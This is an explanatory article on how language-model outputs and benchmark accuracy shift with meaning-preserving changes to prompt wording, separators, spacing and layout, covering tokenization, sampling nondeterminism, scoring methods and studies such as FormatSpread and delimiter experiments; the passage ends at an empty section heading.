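# Sensitivity of Language-Model Outputs to Prompt Phrasing and Formatting

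## Prompts, meaning-preserving changes and how answers are scored

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's output, or its accuracy on a test, changes when someone alters the prompt without altering what it asks. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the instructions, any examples and the user's input. Anyone who tests a model or builds software on one has to choose a wording and layout, and many assume that another choice would have worked as well. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) observed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that research papers rarely report or discuss these choices because of this assumption.

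### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, these can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. A token often includes the space before it. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the string "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!".

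Each token has a number, and the model receives only the numbers. OpenAI's older help page *What are tokens and how to count them* gives 2266 as an example number for " red" and 2296 for " Red". The numbers don't show that these are versions of one word, so the model has to learn the connection in training. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic warned, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The same edit to a prompt may therefore change the input differently from one model version to the next.

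From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

p(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Each run uses all the earlier tokens, so a space, a capital letter or a line break is part of the input just as a word is. If an extra space lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.90 to 0.85, "Tokyo" is still the most probable answer. But if two candidates have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of the same size can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer builds on whichever token is picked.

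The user does not see all the text a model reads and produces. Chat services add tokens that mark who wrote each message and where it ends. Reasoning models also produce working before the visible answer, and OpenAI charges for this working but does not display it.

### Templates and few-shot examples

Software that sends many questions to a model uses a prompt template, a fixed text and layout with a gap where each new input goes. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}", in which the program replaces {TWEET} with each tweet in turn.

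Many templates also contain few-shot examples, which are solved instances of the task that show the model what kind of answer to give. Sometimes the examples replace the instruction entirely. Schulhoff and colleagues show a prompt that consists of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", from which the model has to infer that it should translate into Spanish.

Here is one short question, with one few-shot example, in three layouts:

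```
Name the capital of each country.
Country: Germany
Capital: Berlin
Country: Japan
Capital:
```

```
Name the capital of each country.
COUNTRY: Germany || CAPITAL: Berlin
COUNTRY: Japan || CAPITAL:
```

```
Name the capital of each country.
Country - Germany, Capital - Berlin
Country - Japan, Capital -
```

In each layout, "Japan" is the new input, the Germany–Berlin pair is the few-shot example, and the rest belongs to the template. Sclar and colleagues divide such layouts into descriptors ("Country", "Capital"), separators between a descriptor and its content (a colon, a dash), and the strings that join one field to the next (a line break, two vertical bars, a comma). Their prompts consist of the instruction, then the few-shot examples in the chosen format, then the new input in the same format with the answer left blank. A person would read the three versions above as the same question,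 but their token sequences differ from the second line on.

### What counts as a meaning-preserving change

A meaning-preserving change to a prompt leaves the task and its correct answer the same. Deciding which changes qualify takes judgment, and the quality of an experiment on prompt sensitivity depends on how well its designers make those decisions.

Changing the separators in a prompt preserves its meaning, since no reader takes a question differently when a dash replaces a colon. Sclar and colleagues kept to changes of this sort by treating two formats as equivalent only if they share the same structure and descriptors. Separators, spacing, capitals and numbering style may vary, but words may not. They changed capitals only in the descriptors. Turning "Country" into "COUNTRY" does not alter the meaning, but capitals in the inserted text can matter, since "Polish" and "polish" are different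 words and lower-casing "US" produces "us".

A paraphrase usually counts as a meaning-preserving change. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) lists several ways to ask for a capital, including "Tell me the capital city of Japan" and the unfinished sentence "The capital city of Japan is", and the answer to both is Tokyo. But a paraphrase can preserve the answer for one item and change it for another. Asking "Which city is the seat of government?" instead of asking for the capital gives the same answer for Japan but not for the Netherlands, where the seat of government is The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam. A researcher who uses a program to paraphrase thousands of questions needs some check for such errors.

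It is harder to say whether a change in tone preserves meaning. An anxious request and an offhand one may state the same facts, but a human expert might reasonably treat the anxiety as another relevant fact. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports this problem in tests of models that grade other models' answers. Some rewrites of sentiment reversed almost every grader's verdict, while others reversed almost none. Either the items that almost every grader reversed on were hard for any model, or their rewrites had changed more than the sentiment. Human judgments of the same items would be needed to determine which explanation is correct.

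A new instruction falls outside the definition. Schulhoff and colleagues call the instruction or question that expresses a prompt's core intent its directive, and a prompt with a different directive sets a different task. "Name the capital of Japan and give its population" clearly adds a second request. Additions such as "think step by step" are less obvious cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires equivalent variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Messing advises researchers to treat a switch of output format or reasoning mode as a separate factor, since it may change how a program reads the answers or even what the test measures.

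Messing defines prompt variants more broadly for agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. He counts the whole surrounding program, including its tools and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), as one more variant. This fits poorly with his own rule, because different tools can change what the model can do.

### Run-to-run variation

A different answer after a change of wording does not prove that the wording caused it. Models also give different answers when exactly the same prompt arrives again, and this run-to-run variation is largely deliberate. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software usually draws the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

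p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%.

At temperature zero, a model should give the same output every time it receives the same prompt, but in practice it often does not. Thinking Machines, an AI company, explained one reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers round the numbers they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change that order. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80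 different responses. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 going on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new calculation was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

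Small numerical differences change the output mainly when the most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the shifts in token probabilities and found them negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

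*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Washington State University, gives an idea of how much variation an ordinary user may see between runs. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. They counted an answer as right if it matched the article's finding. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction from the two rows above it.

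| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that in 2025 ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. On about half of those, however, it was wrong every time, so its answer was stable. The answer changed between runs for roughly one hypothesis in eight. In several cases the answers split five to five, Cicek says in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. ChatGPT also leaned heavily towards "true", and in 2025 it was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. The article advises managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. That would expose many of the cases where the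 answer changes, but it would not reveal errors that ChatGPT repeats every time.

The study used the same wording every time, so it measures only run-to-run variation, not prompt sensitivity. The article does not give the temperature or other sampling settings, and newer models have replaced the two it tested, so its percentages are a poor guide to other set-ups.

Still, variation on this scale can mislead anyone who compares wordings. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs of the same prompt will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. An experiment that runs each of two wordings once will record some of these differences as item-level flips, which are questions answered correctly under one wording and wrongly under an equivalent one.

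Repetition helps to separate sampling noise from prompt sensitivity. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question ten times in one wording and uses the standard deviation of the responses to measure sampling noise. It then asks the question in 30 wordings at temperature zero and uses the standard deviation of those responses to measure prompt sensitivity. The 30 wordings include three tones, so the design assumes that tone should not affect the answer, and some rounding noise may remain at temperature zero. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the total variance in results into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation. If an experiment does not estimate run-to-run variation separately, its figure for prompt sensitivity includes that variation and is only an upper bound.

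### Three ways to score an answer

A person or a program then has to decide whether the answer is right. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured spread between the best and worst wordings comes from this step. Suppose the model, if unconstrained, would answer the question above with "The capital of Japan is Tokyo."

Likelihood scoring disregards that sentence. It starts from a fixed list of options, computes how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable option as the answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test with three options per question, adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each option:

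L(option) = Σ_j log p(token j | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

Each additional token lowers an option's summed log-probability, so testers often correct for length, which can change which option scores highest. An option of one token with a probability of 0.3 beats an option of three tokens with 0.6 each, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is only 0.216. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens puts the longer option ahead. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* did not have for closed models, so it scored their generated text instead.

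Likelihood scoring misidentifies a model's answer when the top-scoring option is not the one the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) documented such mismatches in chat models of its time, for the common shortcut of scoring only the first token. A model may also split the probability of one word among "red" and "Red", each with or without a leading space. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) therefore summed the probabilities of all four variants.

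Matching by rule works on the written text. A short program, which Schulhoff and colleagues call an answer extractor, looks for the answer in an agreed place or form, and the extracted answer is then compared with the answer key. This method fails when a correct answer takes a form that the rule does not cover. For example, a rule that requires the output to begin with "Tokyo" would mark the sentence above as an error.

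Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much rule-based scoring understated the accuracy of 36 open-weight models, which they told to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. Llama-3 70B broke this format in over 60% of its answers to open-form mathematics problems. Rule-based scoring put its accuracy 30.4 points lower than reference labels from another model did, and those labels agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample. The larger Gemma-3 models kept to the format almost perfectly when they had to find answers in a passage, but still lost between 27.6 and 30.8 points, often because they added extra words around the right answer. Testers can loosen such rules. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice test, at first gave zero to every response without a letter inside the required tag, then added fallback steps that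 also accept a bare letter or an explicit phrase naming it.

A judge model is a second language model that reads the answer and decides whether it is correct, or which of two answers is better. It can accept "Tokyo" in any phrasing, but it takes more computation. Factors other than quality can bias its verdict, and these differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the judges favored longer answers, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The best-known bias, favoring answers in a certain position, had almost disappeared in the five 2026 language models that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested as judges, but all five still showed a bias related to length. The choice of judge can greatly affect the final score. When Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%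 of the variance in the average rating.

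## Separators, spacing and capital letters

Separators, spacing and capitals are a good place to test prompt sensitivity, because few people would say that changing them alters the question. Sclar and colleagues did the founding study using FormatSpread, a tool that generates many equivalent layouts of one prompt and searches for those on which a model scores best and worst. Later studies made even smaller changes, such as replacing the single character that separates two examples.

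### How FormatSpread generates equivalent formats

FormatSpread uses a grammar, which is a set of rules for building formats out of parts. The basic unit is a field:

field = casing(descriptor) + separator + {text}

The descriptor "passage", with an initial capital and a colon, gives the field "Passage: {text}". A format consists of several fields with a joining string between them. The grammar also has a rule for lists, which multiple-choice questions need. Each list item has a label made up of a word such as "Option", some spacing or none, and a number. The number can be an Arabic numeral, a Roman numeral or a letter, with or without brackets, so the second option may appear as "Option (B)", "OPTION II." or "option[2]".

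Sclar and colleagues wrote these rules by hand to be strict about equivalence. They checked that the grammar could reproduce the formats of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Equivalent formats share the same structure and descriptors, so "Passage: {text}" and "PASSAGE - {text}" are equivalent, but "Text: {text}" is not equivalent to either.

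Further rules keep the formats natural and consistent. If the fields are on one line, no field may contain a line break. Separators that match in the original format must change together. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must also change from "A or B" to "I or II".

Some of the resulting formats are still odd. The permitted separators include a double colon, and a semicolon may follow a passage that already ends in a full stop. Sclar and colleagues estimated from a manual check that under 20% of formats had such unusual combinations, and they found large differences in accuracy whether or not these formats were included.

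### The spread and the search for it

For a set of equivalent formats p_1, …, p_n and a set of test questions D, the spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest:

spread = max_i acc(p_i, D) − min_i acc(p_i, D)

Calculating this exactly is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, a model would have to give 320,000 answers for a single task. FormatSpread therefore treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces many slot machines with unknown odds and can afford only a limited number of plays. Each format is a machine, and each question is a play. The method for choosing the next machine, Thompson sampling, works as follows:

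1. Give every format a probability distribution for its unknown accuracy. Sclar and colleagues use a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose mean is α / (α + β). They start with β = 5 and α = 5x / (1 − x), where x is the accuracy of the task's original format. The mean is then x, except when x is so low that a minimum value for α applies.
2. Draw one random number from each distribution.
3. Take the format with the highest number and test it on a small batch of questions that it has not yet faced.
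4. Add the right answers to that format's α and the wrong answers to its β.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until half the budget is gone. Spend the other half on finding the worst format, by testing the one with the lowest number each time and keeping all the earlier counts.

Suppose the original format has an accuracy of 60%. Every format then starts at Beta(7.5, 5). If one of them gets 15 out of 20 questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(22.5, 10), and its expected accuracy rises to 69%. The distributions are wide at the start, so almost any format can produce the highest number. As results come in, formats with poor records rarely do, and most of the remaining questions go to formats with better records.

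With a budget of 51,200 answers for 320 formats, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the questions equally among the formats came within 4 points. Another bandit method, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each format's observed accuracy, came within only 11 points. The allowance is larger for formats tested on fewer questions. The search needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on models that companies offer only online.

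### Typical and extreme spreads

Sclar and colleagues chose 53 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, 19 of them multiple-choice. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two versions of the open-weight model Falcon-7B, with and without instruction tuning (further training in following instructions). In the main experiment, they drew ten formats at random for each task and used likelihood scoring. The prompts contained one or five few-shot examples, and the researchers kept the examples and their order the same so that only the format varied.

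The median spread was 7.5 accuracy points, and the maximum was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. The median is therefore the better guide to how much accuracy usually varies across ten reasonable layouts. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting and at least 9 in every Falcon setting. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

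Some of the median spread may be due to chance. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If ten equally good formats were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst results would still differ by about 5 points on average. This experiment used the same questions for every format, which reduces the variation due to chance, but the paper does not estimate how much remains.

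In the other direction, ten formats are a small sample, and a larger one is likely to contain better and worse formats. About 17% of tasks can be expected to gain at least 5 points of spread when the sample grows from 10 formats to 20. Sclar and colleagues therefore ran the search over 320 formats on two models:

| Spread over 320 formats, 53 tasks | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | likelihood | start of the written answer |
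| Median | 17.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Mean | 22.1 points | 11.0 points |
| Top quarter of tasks, at least | 29.2 points | 14.8 points |
| Maximum | 87.6 points | 56.2 points |

GPT-3.5 looks much steadier, but the two columns are scored differently. OpenAI did not provide the full probabilities, so the researchers checked whether GPT-3.5's answer text began with the correct option.

This way of scoring probably explains some of GPT-3.5's lowest results. On one mathematics task with five options, its accuracy was 30% in the best format and 1% in the worst. Guessing would give 20%, so a score of 1% suggests the program failed to recognize most of the answers. The worst format on this task had option labels in square brackets, and so did the worst formats on at least eight other tasks. If a model writes "a" where the program looks for "[a]", or the other way round, a correct answer counts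 as wrong. On LLaMA-2-7B, with likelihood scoring, bracket style did not predict accuracy on any task.

When Sclar and colleagues applied the same text-based scoring to the open-weight models, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. They also measured the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong. Across tasks and formats, this share correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for LLaMA-2 and above 0.93 for Falcon. A low score from Falcon therefore usually meant that it had not given a valid answer. Results like these underlie the objection that scoring inflates spreads, but the median of 7.5 points comes from likelihood scoring, in which every answer is a valid option.

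### When a change of format reverses a comparison

The spread also affects comparisons between models, because a change of format can reverse which one scores higher. Sclar and colleagues calculated how often a model that lost by at least 2 points in one format won by at least 2 points in another. The probability was 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, or about one in seven. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, so a researcher who had tried only one of the formats would have had no reason to doubt the outcome.

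Formats that suit one model often do not suit another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57.5% of cases and on Falcon-7B in 55.9%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better format was the same in only 61.1% of pairs. Comparing models on a single fixed format may therefore be unfair, because the format may favor one of them.

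Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing models report a range of results over several formats. They see no need for this when a developer wants one format that works well enough for a product. That exception assumes that the developer tests the format on the model the product will use and tests it again when the model changes.

### The effect of a single change

Sometimes one small edit accounts for almost the whole spread. In one task, the model sorts passages by the type of stereotype they involve (gender, profession, race or religion). Removing the colons from the field labels "passage:" and "answer:" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. On another task, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%.

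An accuracy of 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four categories. Unreadable answers can't explain it, because these figures come from likelihood scoring. The colon plausibly led the model to assign nearly every passage to the same, rarely correct category. If so, a general bias toward one label might have hidden an ability to tell the passages apart.

The effect of an edit also depends on the task and the scoring method. Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy by 10 points on one task, while changing "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals raised it by 7 on another. In a separate table of results for the stereotype task, scored on the written text, the format with colons does better, at 61.2% against 33.2%. Neither table names the model, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for the reversal.

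Most single edits have a much smaller effect. Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 on each of the 53 tasks and found that 11% changed accuracy by at least 5 points under likelihood scoring, and 24% did so when they scored the text the model generated. A developer who makes ten such edits over a year therefore has a good chance of making at least one that changes accuracy by that much.

To find out which parts of a format matter most, the researchers ran 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, using 250 questions per format. For each part, such as the separator, they grouped the formats by the value used and compared the groups' accuracy. They called two groups weakly different if the middle halves of their accuracy distributions did not overlap. By this measure, the style of numbering (A, 1, i) made a weak difference on 45% of tasks, the separator on 43%, the joining string on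 29% and capitalization on 3%. The spacing inside an option label and the style of brackets made no such difference on any task.

A part that scores low here can still matter. Formats with the same capitalization still differ widely in accuracy, and changing the capitals in a particular format can change its accuracy a lot, as the examples above show. The direction of the effect varies across formats, so a general rule such as "avoid capitals" would be of little use. The researchers also found no other feature that reliably predicted a task's spread. Under likelihood scoring, for example, average prompt length had almost no correlation with spread (r = −0.02).

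### Whether accuracy changes smoothly between neighboring formats

If similar formats had similar accuracy, a developer could test a few and infer the rest, and an automatic search could start anywhere and improve the format one edit at a time. Sclar and colleagues tested whether this holds on 24 tasks. For each task, they built 300 chains of three formats, each format differing from the previous one by a single edit, and recorded how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both.

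Accuracy rose or fell steadily along 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Three different results in random order would do so 33.3% of the time, because two of their six possible orders are steadily rising or falling. Sclar and colleagues conclude that methods which improve a prompt by small steps are likely to work poorly, which is why FormatSpread samples from the whole set instead.

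The result also suggests that edits interact. If each part of a format had a fixed effect, so that a dash always lowered accuracy by 3 points and capitals always raised it by 2, two successive edits to different parts would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time. The measured share was only a third. However, the researchers used only 250 questions per format and scored the text the model wrote. An accuracy of 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and that much noise also pulls the share towards one third. The many small effects may also hide a pattern among the large ones.

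The effect of a format on accuracy is hard to predict, but the format itself can be identified from the model's internal activations. The researchers recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-7B's last layer (the numbers it computes just before the first token of its answer) for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats. They reduced the 4,096 numbers to the 100 combinations that varied most and trained a separate program to identify the format from them. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. On tasks where two combinations were enough to tell the formats apart, the spread in accuracy between formats also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.42 with one example in the prompt and 0.56 with five. These correlations are moderate and don't show that the differences in activations cause the errors.

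### One space before the answer letter

A prompt can look the same to a reader but reach the model in two forms. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. A space normally separates the colon from the letter. The tester can put this space at the end of the prompt and compare the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D", or leave it out and compare " A", " B", " C" and " D". As explained above, "A" and " A" are different tokens with different numbers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found both conventions in published research and compared them on 15 open-weight models.

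On MMLU, a widely used test with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, all 15 models did better when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of them were statistically significant. They also changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% when it was in the letter's token. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11 points.

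A control suggests that the token itself is responsible. When the options had numbers instead of letters, the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B split " 1" into a space and a "1", so both conventions led to the same final token. Accuracy was 62.21% with either one.

Unlike the edits in FormatSpread, this one shifted results in a consistent direction, so *Mind the Gap* could recommend one convention for everyone. The problem is specific to likelihood scoring, because a model that writes its own answer produces the space itself. Even with likelihood scoring, the difference on Llama 3.1 8B shrank to half a point and was no longer significant when the model reasoned step by step before the answer letter.

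### The character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the delimiter, the character that separates one few-shot example from the next. The team, from Meta and New York University, tried 30 delimiters: the line break and 29 symbols such as the comma, the hash sign and the question mark. The questions and examples stayed the same. These are the results on MMLU, for the instruction-tuned versions of the open models:

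| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (ampersand) | 52.0% (line break) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% (dollar sign) | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (question mark) | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.97% (question mark) | 78.59% (at sign) | 45.6 |

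The article's summary gives Qwen a spread of 23.5 points, because it overlooks the score for the dollar sign in the full results.

The spread on two other tests, one of school science and one of common sense, ranged from 1.8 points (Qwen on science) to 40 points (Llama-3.1-70B on common sense). Sometimes one delimiter produced most of the spread. Gemma, for example, scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on the common-sense test with 29 of the delimiters, but 65.0% with the question mark.

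GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points is similarly unrepresentative. It scored between 61.0% and 78.6% with 28 of the 30 delimiters, and lower only with the colon (48.9%) and the question mark (33.0%). These two may not be neutral separators, because an example that ends in "Answer: B?" can look like a doubtful answer, and one that ends in "Answer: B:" can look as if an explanation is about to follow. The question mark was the worst delimiter in six of the 13 combinations of model and test.

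The full results also qualify the claim that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. If all three smaller models receive the same character, Qwen leads on MMLU with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama-3.1-8B can come first only if each model gets a different character, which is less likely to happen by accident but easy to arrange for anyone who wants to favor a particular model.

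### How Su and colleagues scored the answers

Su and colleagues used a standard testing program to score the open models by likelihood. Low scores for these models therefore can't be caused by unreadable answers, although the option with the highest probability may differ from what the model would have written.

The researchers scored GPT-4o differently, using the text it wrote, because OpenAI's interface did not give them the probabilities they needed. The program's original rule for finding the answer failed on this text, so they replaced it with their own. The new rule matches a letter from A to D at the start of the response or after a word such as "answer" or "option". It does not cover letters in bold type or responses that give the option's content without its letter. The article doesn't report how many responses the rule missed under each delimiter. Without that count, GPT-4o's 33.0%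 should not be treated as a measure of lost ability, because it may reflect wrong answers, unreadable answers or both.

The open models' scores also may not reflect normal use. Llama-3.1-8B reached 52% at best in this experiment, while the same instruction-tuned model scored 67% to 69% on MMLU in *Mind the Gap*, without any examples. Su and colleagues say they aimed for a consistent procedure that resembles ordinary use, not for the highest scores. They put the examples and the question together in one chat message. Their published settings also seem to remove the space between "Answer:" and the letter, which *Mind the Gap* suggests could matter.

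A side experiment by Su and colleagues also suggests this. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a public set of instructions and tested it with all 30 delimiters. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed between 57.0% and 58.1%. A second version, trained with randomly varied delimiters, stayed between 54.3% and 56.5%. They report the random delimiters as a failed remedy because they brought no improvement over ordinary training. But accuracy varied by only about 1 to 2 points in both versions, and both scored higher than the larger Llama-3.1-8B did with any delimiter. Evidently, even small models don't always have large spreads. The article gives no scores for Llama-3.2-3B before the training, so it's unclear whether the training made it stable or it was stable already.

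### Why the delimiter might matter

To look for a cause, Su and colleagues used a task in which the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the delimiter. The researchers suspected that the delimiter affects attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

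They compared the line break with the space. For each prompt, they calculated a score for the key the model had to find and compared it with the average score of the other keys. The correct key's score was 25% higher with the line break, a statistically significant difference (t = 15.59). They suggest that a good delimiter steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the input.

The method limits what one can conclude from this result. The scores come from feature ablation, which removes or replaces one piece of the input at a time and measures how much the output changes. This shows how strongly each key influences the answer, but does not directly read the model's attention weights. A model that answers correctly must depend on the correct key, so a higher score may only reflect the fact that the line break leads to more correct answers. The test also covers only one model and two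 delimiters. The result is consistent with the idea that models identify the end of an example more easily when the delimiter is familiar. In a public set of training data that the researchers examined, the line break was by far the most frequent of the delimiters they listed, at 67%.

### Naming the delimiter in the prompt

Naming the delimiter in the prompt should help if models have difficulty recognizing where examples end. Su and colleagues told the models in an opening line that the following questions were "separated by" the chosen character. Average accuracy over the 30 delimiters rose for all three models on all three tests. On MMLU, the gain was 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 points for each of the two Llama models. On the common-sense test, it was over 25 points for both Llama models and 1.5 for Qwen.

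They describe this as a gain in robustness, but the average can rise while the results remain just as scattered. The spreads below are calculated from the full results:

| Model and test | Spread without the line | Spread with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 5.1 | 2.1 |
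| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, common sense | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, science | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The spread became smaller in five cases and larger in four. On the common-sense test, Llama-3.1-8B improved greatly with most delimiters but stayed at 28% with the underscore, so the gap between its best and worst scores grew.

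It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from naming the delimiter. Based on the replication instructions, the original prompts for the common-sense and science tests seem to have had no opening line, so the new line introduced the question-and-answer examples as well as naming the delimiter. A fair comparison would include an opening line that doesn't mention the delimiter. The original MMLU prompts already had an introduction, so the 14.2-point gain for Qwen on that test is better evidence for the effect of naming.

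The researchers also recommend two delimiters, the line break and the exclamation mark, which did well on the three smaller open models. On GPT-4o, however, the exclamation mark gave the third-lowest score, 61.0%, and the line break the sixth-lowest, 67.1%. As in FormatSpread, a choice that suited one model did not necessarily suit another.

### Markdown, JSON and YAML

An earlier paper, *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues at Microsoft and MIT, 2024), compared plain text with three common formats for laying out a whole prompt. Markdown marks headings with hash signs. JSON encloses named pieces of text in quotation marks and braces. YAML uses lists and names followed by colons. The paper tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

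The best format depended on the model. On MMLU, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a late-2023 preview version of GPT-4 scored higher with Markdown (81.2%) than with JSON (73.9%). GPT-4 was also more consistent on individual questions. The GPT-3.5 models gave the same answer under Markdown and JSON 16% of the time, whereas the GPT-4 models gave the same answer more than half the time for every pair of formats.

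The largest gap came from GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer prompts, on a test of Python programming. It solved 76.2% of the problems with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found that with JSON the model usually wrote out its reasoning and stopped before producing any code. A user would have received no working program, but the low score is weak evidence that the model couldn't have written one.

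The prompts in this study sometimes differed in content, although He and colleagues intended to change only their structure. For the task of finding names in financial documents, the plain-text and JSON prompts include a short sample of the required answer format and an instruction for documents that contain no names. The YAML prompt printed in the appendix lacks both. GPT-3.5 did worst with YAML on this task, scoring 24.6% against 37.2% for plain text, and these omissions may explain part of the difference.

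## The choice and order of examples and answer options

Writing a few-shot prompt involves choosing examples and ordering them, and writing a multiple-choice question involves ordering the options. None of these decisions changes the correct answer, but each can bias a model toward particular answers. The effects of formatting are mostly irregular, but these biases are sometimes consistent in direction, which lets researchers estimate and subtract them.

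### Three biases from few-shot examples

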